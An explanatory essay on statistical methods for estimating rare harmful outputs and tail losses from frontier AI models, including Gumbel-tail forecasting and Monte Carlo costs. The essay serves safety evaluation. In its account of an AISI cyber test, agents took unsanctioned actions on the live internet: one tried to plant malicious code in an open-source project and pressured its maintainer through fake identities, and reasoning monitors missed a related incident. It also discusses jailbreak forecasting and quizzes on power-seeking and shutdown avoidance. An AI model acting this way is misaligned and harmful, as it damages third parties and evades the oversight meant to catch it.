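# Estimating the Tail Risk of Frontier AI Harms under Repeated Stress Scenarios

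## What a tail estimate measures and why it is expensive

Tail risk is the probability and size of the rare, extreme losses in a loss distribution. Insurers and banks have long measured it because a firm can profit in 199 years out of 200 and become insolvent in the other. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, pose a similar problem. Most requests to them end harmlessly, but the extreme losses would come from misuse, such as someone obtaining working help with an attack, or from failure, such as an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) damaging a system it was not asked to touch.

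The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a reason to put figures on such losses, because it requires them to express their risk estimates in an adequate format. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the code's examples, which run from labels such as "moderate" or "critical" to a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros.

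A tail estimate holds for only one deployment condition, meaning one combination of model version, users, tools, safeguards and volume of requests. When the condition changes, analysts have to make the estimate again. They also repeat it under stress scenarios, which are stated adverse conditions such as a failed filter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even innocent rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Srivastava (2026) proposes in *R-BED* that every piece of evidence about a deployed system carry an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change to one component voids only the evidence that rested on it. Nobody has validated that scheme empirically, but its premise that evidence goes out of date as a system changes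 seems right, and it means that the expense of making an estimate recurs.

### From one output to a year of losses

Language models draw their outputs at random, so the same request can produce thousands of refusals and then a usable answer. Query risk is the probability that one fixed request produces a harmful output. Angell and colleagues write it, in slightly different symbols, as

$$Q(c) = P_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\,[\,h(x;c) = 1\,]$$

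where $c$ is the request, $x$ an output drawn from the model $p$, and $h$ the judge, meaning the classifier or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful. They put 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five fairly small open models, without any jailbreak (a prompt written to get round safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, picking the likeliest next word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful output. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% and reached 63.9%; Olmo-3-7B went from 0.3% to 17.9%. A safety test that takes one answer per request can therefore miss most of the requests with a nonzero risk, and can fail to separate two models that differ.

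The frequency of harmful events in a deployment also depends on traffic. One million requests a day, each with a query risk of $10^{-6}$, produce one harmful output a day on average. Angell and colleagues give this example in a footnote but conflate the average with the chance of at least one harmful output in a day, which is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}$, or about 63%, if failures are independent. A common factor, such as an exploit that many users share, would concentrate the failures on fewer days, with more failures on each. Real traffic also mixes requests with very different query risks, and a few dangerous requests may cause nearly all the harmful events.

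A harmful output need not harm anyone. A filter may stop it, or the user may do nothing with it. Srivastava splits the expected loss per request accordingly:

$$E[L] = P(F)\; P(H \mid F)\; E[S \mid H, F]$$

Here $F$ is a specified kind of failure, $H$ is harm that results after the safeguards have acted, and $S$ is the severity of that harm in money or some other measurable unit. Each factor needs its own evidence, and repeated sampling from a model provides evidence only for the first. The formula leaves out harm that arises without a technical failure, through misuse or a system working as intended. Srivastava treats that harm separately.

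Over a year, the same deployment handles 365 million requests and is expected to fail 365 times. Suppose, with invented figures, that one failure in 1,000 leads to harm and that the average harm costs 50,000 dollars. The expected loss is then 365 × 0.001 × 50,000, or 18,250 dollars a year. Very different distributions of total loss have this same expected value. Every harm might cost exactly 50,000 dollars, or one harm in 10,000 might cost 500 million dollars and the rest nothing. A single 500-million-dollar loss could bankrupt an insurer that could easily cover the 50,000-dollar losses.

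### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Two measures describe the extreme part of a loss distribution. Value at risk (VaR) is the level that a year's loss has only a small, stated probability of exceeding, such as 0.5%. Expected shortfall (ES), sometimes called CVaR, is the average loss in the cases at or above VaR.

If the five worst losses in 1,000 simulated years are 20, 25, 35, 60 and 110 million dollars, the VaR at the 0.5% level is 20 million dollars, because losses reach that amount in five of the thousand years. The ES is the mean of those five losses, 50 million. If the worst year cost 1,110 million instead of 110 million, the VaR would stay at 20 million and the ES would rise to 250 million. The merit of ES is that it reflects the size of the worst losses, but it depends on very few years. In the second case, a single simulated year accounts for 89% of the ES.

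VaR and ES also rank the two versions of the invented deployment in opposite orders. In the version where every harm costs 50,000 dollars and harms arrive independently, the 0.5% VaR is 150,000 dollars (a year with three harms) and the ES is about 156,000. In the catastrophic version, a 500-million-dollar year has a probability of about 0.004%, far below 0.5%, so the VaR is zero. The ES, averaged over exactly the worst 0.5% of years, is 3.65 million dollars. An analyst who looked only at VaR would therefore judge the deployment that can lose half a billion dollars to be the safer one. If that analyst simulated 1,000 years to check, there would be about a 96% chance that none of them was catastrophic.

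VaR and CVaR both require a distribution of losses, and for frontier AI somebody has to build one from little evidence. Ziosi and colleagues list both among the measures that analysts can take from a probability distribution of consequences, and they warn that quantitative scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Loss of control over an AI system has no relevant historical record, and people disagree about whether anyone should publish a tail figure in such a case.

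### Direct Monte Carlo and its cost

Direct Monte Carlo estimates a probability by sampling many times from the system itself and counting the events. An analyst draws $N$ outputs, finds $k$ harmful ones and reports $k/N$. Each draw equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$, and the mean of $N$ independent draws has variance $p(1-p)/N$. The square root of that, divided by $p$, is the relative standard error:

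$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

For small $p$, the relative standard error is close to $1/\sqrt{pN}$, where $pN$ is the expected number of harmful events in $N$ samples. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many events the analyst observes. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 events, which takes about $10^8$ samples when $p = 10^{-6}$.

| Probability of the event | Samples for a 50% error | Samples for a 10% error | Samples a year for 20 conditions, monthly, at 10% |
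|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 400 | about 9,900 | 2.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 million | 240 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 million | 100 million | 24 billion |

The last column shows the effect of repetition. Twenty deployment conditions, each estimated afresh every month, make 240 estimates a year, which require $2.4 \times 10^{10}$ samples at a probability of one in a million. If an answer runs to 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the model has to write 12 trillion tokens and the judge has to read them. Accepting a 50% error still requires nearly a billion samples a year.

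Repeated sampling is far more expensive for agents because a single run can last many hours. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during its cyber evaluations, and says the runs involved took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A hundred million runs of ten hours each would take about 114,000 years of running time. A developer can finish sooner by running many agents in parallel, but still has to pay for all those hours.

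Direct Monte Carlo is an unbiased estimator, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. With $p = 10^{-6}$ and 10,000 samples, about 99 repetitions in 100 return zero, and nearly all the others return $10^{-4}$, which is a hundred times too high, so every individual estimate is badly wrong even though the average is right. Variance measures this scatter between repetitions, and as Angell and colleagues point out for their own method, it determines an unbiased estimator's error. A faster unbiased method therefore has to catch more events per sample. Other methods accept some bias, a consistent error in one direction, in return for much less scatter. An analyst who can do only one run may well do better with a slightly biased method, but repeating the run would reveal only the scatter, not the bias.

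The same arithmetic applies to simulating losses. One simulated year in 200 falls in the worst 0.5%, so getting 100 tail years requires simulating 20,000 years. The estimate needs even more simulated years if a few huge losses dominate the tail.

### What 122 agent runs can resolve

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cyber evaluation that gives a fair idea of how many runs are realistic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity.

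In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

Ten events in 122 runs give a pooled rate of 8.2%. The 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions that works reasonably well with small counts, runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. Even for an event this common, the upper end of the interval is about three times the lower end. If AISI had seen no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate would still have been about 2.5%, since zero events in $N$ independent runs give an upper bound of roughly $3/N$. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million runs with no events.

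These intervals assume that runs are independent and share one probability, but neither was true of AISI's runs. Of the 19 separate actions that AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By subtraction, the actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models, so the pooled rate of 8.2% does not describe any single model. Two problems also complicate the Mythos 5 rate. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public code-sharing platform, and later agents found and used them. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI is not yet willing to estimate how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

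AISI's 19 actions fell in 10 runs and clustered into a few connected behaviours, so the number of events could be 19, 10 or fewer, depending on what is counted. The boundary of an unsanctioned action was also unclear to the agents. OpenAI notes in its account of the test that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could use the open internet. The actions also varied in severity. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs used public tunnelling services to expose locally hosted attack tools to the internet, which is much less severe than attacking a software project through forged reviewers. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so in Srivastava's terms the test recorded ten failures but provided no observations for the severity factor.

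A rate also depends on where the counting starts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% figure is the probability of an attack once a run has reached a dangerous point. Few runs may reach it, so multiplying 83% by the number of runs in a deployment could overestimate the number of attacks.

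### Judges and their errors

An event can be counted only if it is detected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the automated search had overlooked. Anthropic then expanded the search to 481 million transcripts, filtered them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million does not estimate the risk in any particular setting, because the pool included non-cyber evaluations, training environments and logs of subordinate agents, many of them with no sign of internet access.

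For single outputs the judge is usually a fine-tuned model. The one Angell and colleagues used gives each output a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. A different cut-off would define a different event, with a different probability. Whatever the cut-off, a judge makes mistakes in both directions. If it flags a share $s$ of the truly harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the measured rate tends towards

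$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If the true rate of harmful outputs is $p = 10^{-6}$, and a judge flags a fraction $s = 0.9$ of harmful outputs and $f = 0.001$ of harmless ones, the measured rate is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the true rate. More sampling makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. In $10^8$ outputs, the judge would flag about 100,000, of which only 90 would be harmful.

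Results of the "at least one in 10,000" kind are especially vulnerable to judge errors. If a model never produced a harmful output but the judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, about 63% of requests would still show at least one "harmful" output after 10,000 samples. A claim about events at a rate of $10^{-4}$ therefore needs a judge whose false alarms are rarer than that, and showing this takes a large sample of outputs known to be harmless. The example does not refute the finding about Llama-3.1-8B, since the real judge may be much more accurate and its errors would vary with the request.

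People can remove false alarms by re-reading what a judge flags, as AISI did when it combined automated scanning of transcripts with expert analysis. Misses are harder to catch because nobody re-reads the outputs that the judge doesn't flag. Misses also need not be random, so a judge with a good average record can still fail on the events that make up the tail. For example, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's reasoning treated the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to treat it as simulated too.

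### What a reference calculation can check

A method that needs less computation is usually compared with a slower, fuller reference calculation, most often direct Monte Carlo with many more samples. Angell and colleagues, for instance, compare estimates from 1,000 samples per request with direct Monte Carlo estimates from 10,000. Agreement shows that the faster method gives roughly the result that the same set-up would give if it ran for longer. The comparison can therefore expose a coding mistake or a badly fitted curve.

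The reference also has sampling error. At a query risk of $10^{-3}$, 10,000 samples yield ten events on average and a relative error of 32%. At $10^{-4}$, they yield one event on average and a relative error of 100%. A request with no harmful output in 10,000 samples could have any query risk from zero to about $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The check is therefore most reliable for more common events, which least need a shortcut. To check an estimate of $10^{-6}$ directly, researchers would need the $10^8$ samples that the shortcut was supposed to save. In practice, they can compare the methods at probabilities large enough to measure by direct sampling and assume that the methods also agree at lower ones.

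Even a perfect reference uses the same requests, judge and simulated environment as the shortcut, so a fault in any of these shifts both numbers together. Anthropic met this limit when it built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. In the copy, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, roughly 30% of the time. More runs would make those percentages more precise. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Before the incidents, it had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, and more sampling from the older tests would not have produced such an exercise.

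## Forecasting the worst request from a small test set

Repeated sampling estimates the query risk of a request that somebody has already written. A deployment brings millions of requests that nobody has tested, and a few of them may carry most of the risk. Anthropic describes a jailbreak technique that fails in thousands of test attempts and then works after a million attempts in deployment. OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how often a behaviour occurs under realistic prompts, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the simulation loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

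Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose extrapolating instead. They measure the query risk of every request in a small test set, fit a trend to the highest values, and extend it to the size of the deployment. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use the same theory to set the height of flood defences from a few decades of river records.

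### Three measures of risk at deployment scale

Suppose a deployment receives $n$ requests with query risks $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Jones and colleagues define three measures of its risk.

Worst-query risk is the largest of the $p_i$, roughly the success rate of the best jailbreak that anyone tries. Behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose query risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%, so it counts only requests that produce the harmful output routinely. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output when the model answers each request once:

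$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low, as in the earlier example of a million requests, each with a query risk of one in a million.

All three measures depend on the most dangerous requests. Let $Q(n)$ be the query risk that one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. A test set of 1,000 requests gives a fair estimate of $Q(100)$ and a rough one of $Q(1{,}000)$. The highest query risk in a deployment of 100,000 requests will be near $Q(100{,}000)$, which the test set is too small to estimate directly.

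### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues first convert each query risk to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A query risk of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37. As $p$ approaches 1, the score grows without limit.

According to extreme value theory, the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of distribution, if it settles at all. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong with the Gumbel family, whose distribution function is

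$$F(x) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right)$$

where $\mu$ sets the location and $\beta$ the spread. The survival function $S(x) = 1 - F(x)$ is the probability of exceeding $x$. Write $\varepsilon = e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$. Far out in the tail $\varepsilon$ is tiny, so $1 - e^{-\varepsilon} \approx \varepsilon$, and therefore

$$\ln S(x) \approx -\frac{x-\mu}{\beta}$$

which is a straight line in $x$. They argue that the tail of the individual scores is also close to a straight line if the maxima follow a Gumbel distribution.

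The fit uses only the ten highest scores in the test set. The $i$-th highest of $m$ scores stands for a survival probability of about $i/m$. Ordinary least squares then finds the line $\ln S = a\psi + b$, with a negative slope $a$. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the score that one request in $n$ reaches, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$. (The printed formula has $\ln n - b$, which does not follow from the line above it.) Converting the score back to a probability gives

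$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

Since $a$ is negative, $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

It is less certain why the Gumbel family should apply. Jones and colleagues note that a language model's loss falls as a power of training effort, and they compare searching more requests for the worst one to putting more effort into optimisation. This analogy makes the assumption plausible, but the case for it depends on how well the forecasts perform.

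### A forecast worked by hand

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% starts at a query risk $p$ of $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% at $10^{-4}$. The values of $-\ln p$ are 13.8 and 9.21, so going from the worst 1 in 100 requests to the worst 1 in 1,000 multiplies $-\ln p$ by 2/3. Applying the same factor for two more tenfold increases gives 4.09, so the forecast query risk for the worst of 100,000 requests is $e^{-4.09}$, or about 1.7%.

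If the factor were 0.75 instead, the forecast would be about 0.56%. The factor would be 0.75 if the top 1% had started at $4.6 \times 10^{-6}$ rather than $10^{-6}$, and a few requests in the test set could easily make that difference.

| Requests in deployment | Worst request, factor 2/3 | Worst request, factor 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | 0.10% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.56% |
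| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 16% | 5.4% |

The same line gives the other two measures. With the factor 2/3, $-\ln p$ falls to 4.61, a query risk of 1%, at about one request in 51,000. That is the behaviour frequency for a threshold of 1%. For a threshold of 50%, the behaviour frequency is about one request in 2.4 billion.

Estimating aggregate risk requires averaging $p$ over the whole fitted tail. The riskiest 1% of requests contribute an average of $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ harmful outputs per request received, so 100,000 requests have about a 12% chance of producing at least one harmful output. The chance could be as high as 21% if all the remaining requests had query risks just below one in a million. About nine-tenths of the 12% comes from the riskiest 0.1% of requests, and a test set of 1,000 contains about one of those. An analyst who averaged only the measured query risks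 would therefore usually miss most of the risk.

### How well the misuse forecasts did

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 requests for information about each. They discarded requests that already contained the key word of the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

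Most of the work defined a harmful output as one fixed sentence per substance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the sentence gives the sentence's exact probability in a single pass, without sampling. The researchers could therefore compute the query risk of all 100,000 requests, even when that risk was very small, and compare each forecast with the true maximum.

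They forecast the worst-query risk of deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 requests from test sets of 100 to 1,000. They compared the Gumbel-tail method, which fits a line to the top ten test scores, with a log-normal fit, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal fit.

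| Requests in test set | Gumbel-tail error, 10,000 requests | Gumbel-tail error, 90,000 requests | Log-normal error, 10,000 requests | Log-normal error, 90,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 2.10 | 2.77 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 1.16 | 2.10 | 2.72 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 2.10 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.21 | 2.03 | 2.51 |

Larger test sets helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the log-normal fit. The log-normal errors rise as the deployment grows, but most of the Gumbel-tail errors are lower at 90,000 requests than at 10,000, although Jones and colleagues say that both methods degrade. The results for 90,000 requests come from few trials, because 100,000 requests can supply only one deployment of that size for each substance and model.

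The Gumbel-tail forecast was within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. The success rate was higher, at 86%, in a separate setting where the researchers forecast the risk at 90,000 requests from 900.

Underestimates matter most for safety, and the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as the mark of an unbiased method. But a forecast of exactly $Q(n)$ would be too low about 63% of the time, because each of the $n$ requests has a one in $n$ chance of exceeding that level, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The Gumbel-tail method's 34% is below both figures, so it tended to overestimate in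 this experiment.

Forecasts of behaviour frequency were more accurate. For these, the researchers used the probability of the key word, given the request and the start of the answer. They made a forecast only when the test set had too few requests above the threshold to measure the frequency directly. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail method, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal fit. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the Gumbel-tail error, but a developer with only one test set can't do this. For aggregate risk, with test sets of 1,000 requests and deployments of up to 500,000, the errors were 1.3 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

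#### Harmful answers in any wording

A fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm because a model can give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew 100 answers per request, or 500 where harmful answers were scarce, and counted the share that contained the key word. They then forecast deployments of 1,000 to 10,000 requests. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest query risk in the test set. When no test request reached a query risk of 50% but some deployment request did, the forecast gave a warning 75% of the time.

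These errors look much smaller than those for fixed sentences partly because the query risks were larger. 100 samples per request are too few to distinguish a query risk of one in 10,000 from zero, so the experiment provides little evidence about very rare outputs.

Sampling also takes more compute. For a test set of 1,000 requests, using a fixed sentence takes 1,000 passes through the model, while drawing 100 samples per request takes 100,000 full answers. Re-estimating the risk for 20 deployment conditions every month takes 240,000 passes or 24 million answers a year. Estimates of query risk that take less compute could be used instead, as Angell and colleagues have shown on rewordings of benchmark requests and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also suggests.

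### Power-seeking answers and red-teaming budgets

Jones and colleagues then applied the method to models that misbehave without an attacker. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, across 21 fields such as sales and medicine. They paired these with multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action: 41 questions on seeking power, 33 on avoiding shutdown and 33 on the model copying itself or important information elsewhere. The query risk was the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the misaligned option, and the forecast was for the worst system prompt in a deployment rather than the worst user request.

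The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, or about 15%, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The errors were 0.19 and 0.28, respectively, when no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer would need a forecast. The two methods did about equally well on averages over groups of ten questions. These results suggest that the approach also works outside jailbreaks, but, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, choosing option A in a quiz is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

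The last experiment used the forecasts to plan red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A tester with a fixed budget could buy many attack requests written by a cheap model or fewer written by a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. Forecasting from small samples of each picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options actually differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They tended to be too high, and increasingly so the further they extrapolated.

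All these models date from 2024, several generations before the Claude models in AISI's evaluation. The shape of the tail depends on the model, even though the mathematics doesn't, so the measured errors may not apply to newer models.

### Where the straight line fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses why these forecasts go wrong. Part of the error is noise from fitting a line to ten points. The rest comes from tails that aren't straight and test sets that are missing some kinds of request that matter.

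The noise biases the forecast upward. On average, the highest scores in a test set are rarer than their assigned ranks imply, so the forecast rises too steeply. With 44 test requests and 891 in deployment, on a perfectly straight tail, the average forecast would be right for a deployment about 2.7 times as large. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias exactly. The forecasts still scatter, and at those sizes the effect is like misjudging the number of deployment requests by a factor of about 15. Fitting more points usually reduces the scatter, but it also brings in less extreme requests, where the tail may have a different slope.

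The tail may also bend, as it does for a normal distribution, whose maxima converge to a Gumbel distribution even though its log-survival curve is not straight. Over two or three orders of magnitude, a slight bend can change the forecast a lot. The formula also implies that if each tenfold increase in requests multiplies $-\ln p$ by a constant below 1, then $p$ approaches 1 as requests accumulate. The method therefore assumes that some request in the distribution would produce the harmful output almost every time. If a model's worst query risk levels off at, say, 2%, a long enough forecast will be too high.

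The assumption that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution seems the most fragile. Jones and colleagues guaranteed it by drawing both from the same pool of generated requests, but real users' requests are more varied. If one request in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. When the test set contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary requests, and the forecast can be far too low even though both sets came from the same source.

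Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in this direction on real prompts. They took 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and defined the risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. They tried eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst deployment size for each model, the median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear relation to model size.

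In Jones and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the forecasts tended to be too high. The number of test prompts may matter as much as their source. In a related analysis of toxic or flagged WildChat prompts, with deployments ten times the size of the test set, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't assume that the method will overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it.

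#### Attackers and changing traffic

Jones and colleagues considered only non-adaptive attackers, who send requests without learning from the replies. An attacker who builds on successful requests will reach the dangerous part of the distribution much sooner than random draws would. In a password-guarding test that Schwarzer and Niekum built, the mildest family of attack prompts never reached a success probability of 0.7%, while prompts that an algorithm had optimised against the model exceeded 50% for 25 of 40 passwords. When test sets contained only the mildest family and deployments contained the others, the forecast's typical error rose from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude (mean squared errors of 3.08 and 13.83).

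Checking that test traffic resembles real traffic overall doesn't solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by two standard measures and still differ by any amount at the extreme that determines the worst case, if the deployment is large enough. A bound on the tail itself would be more useful. If analysts assume that requests at every high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in testing, they can account for this by forecasting for ten times as many requests. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 requests from 1.7% to 6.5%. The adjustment is a simple way to run a stress scenario, but the factor of ten still has to be justified.

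A forecast can accurately predict the probability of the target text and still be wrong about the risk of harm. That probability leaves out every other wording of the same answer, so it will often understate the risk. The key-word measure may overstate it, since it assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's answer. A single correct sentence about a substance is also much less than working help with an attack.

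### Training a model so that its tail can be forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum respond to poor forecasts by changing the model rather than the forecasting method. If a model's scores on common requests are only weakly related to its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common requests can predict the rare scores. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) could strengthen that relationship.

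At each training step, they randomly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the usual line to the ten highest test scores, extend it, and compare it with the highest scores in the simulated deployment. The training loss is the weighted sum of squared differences, which they minimize by gradient descent. They draw a new split each time because, with a fixed split, the model learned to raise the scores of particular test tasks, and the improvement did not carry over to new tasks.

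Two restrictions keep the training from doing damage. A gradient filter lets through a change to a task's score only if it would lower the risk, and a penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour. Schwarzer and Niekum measure success by the squared error of the forecast for the worst task, on task sets held out from training. The improvement factor is the original model's error divided by the trained model's error.

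In the password game, a system prompt contains a secret word and tells the model never to reveal it. The risk of a request is the probability that the very next token is the password. Schwarzer and Niekum trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. The mean squared forecast error fell from 3.08 to 0.070, so a typical error shrank from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to about 0.3. The improvement factor averaged about 60 across runs, though the ratio of the two mean errors is 44. Training the model simply to minimise leaks improved the forecast by a factor below 6, and so did applying a correction to the original model's forecasts. (An earlier version of the paper gave about 16 for leak minimisation because of a calculation error.)

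The second test used a small agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. About one layout in 650 contained many traps. Forecast training improved the forecast by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher reward. With a correction added to both, the factors were 52 for forecast training and 26 for ordinary training. This is the only agent in the experiments, despite the paper's title. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on a frontier model or on an agent that uses tools for hours.

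#### The cost in performance

When the researchers could compute the grid agent's risk exactly, its average reward on ordinary layouts rose by 27%, compared with 18% under ordinary reward training. When they had to estimate the risk from sampled runs, the outcome depended on the number of runs. With one run per task, the forecast still improved by a factor of 6.5, but average reward fell from 0.76 to 0.16. With 16 runs per task, the forecast improved by a factor of 29.7 and average reward rose to 0.91. A developer of long-running agents is much more likely to be limited to one run per task than to have 16.

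The trained password models answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, compared with 15 for the original model and between 0 and 9 for the models trained only to minimise leaks. In the first attempt on WildChat prompts, the penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour mistakenly acted on the token that opens the model's reasoning instead of the first token of its reply. The three models that the researchers checked gave no usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts, and most replies consisted of asterisks. The measured forecasts still improved greatly, by a factor of 326 on average for the 4-billion-parameter model. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for the method, but the runs do show that a developer could make a model's failures highly predictable by ruining the model, and that the forecast error alone would not reveal the damage.

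They propose minimal-change training to avoid such damage. It keeps risk scores near their original values and limits how much their spread can change. It improved forecasts by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and 3.2 on WildChat, where the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The gain is modest, but I trust it more than the larger factors.

### Whether a predictable tail is a smaller one

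Training a model to be more predictable can make it less safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained on the password game with a fixed split and without the gradient filter, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The loss function penalises forecasts that are too high as much as those that are too low, so it does not favour low risk.

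With the filter, the highest leak probability on new passwords fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as under direct leak minimisation. In the grid world, the worst loss of reward fell to between a quarter and a third of its former size.

Much of the improvement in the forecast may come from the tail scores moving closer together, which shrinks the forecast error even when the line fits no better. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this by rescaling the trained models' tails to their original spread. In the harder password game, the main method's improvement factor dropped from 185 to 0.20, so the rescaled forecast was five times worse than the original model's. The factor for minimal-change training fell only from 4.4 to 3.45. They treat the rescaling as a diagnostic and not as the proper measure of success, and a smaller spread does help anyone who needs a forecast. But on this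 measure, only minimal-change training made the tail straighter. It also reduced the risk much less, lowering the highest leak probability by 2.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 44.5 for the main method.

The fall of 40 orders of magnitude is in the probability of one token in one position. A model could achieve it by revealing the password later in its reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. The trained model never leaked it. If the replies were independent, this supports an upper bound of about 0.04% on the trained model's leak rate for those prompts. That is reassuring, but it doesn't establish a fall of anywhere near 40 orders of magnitude.

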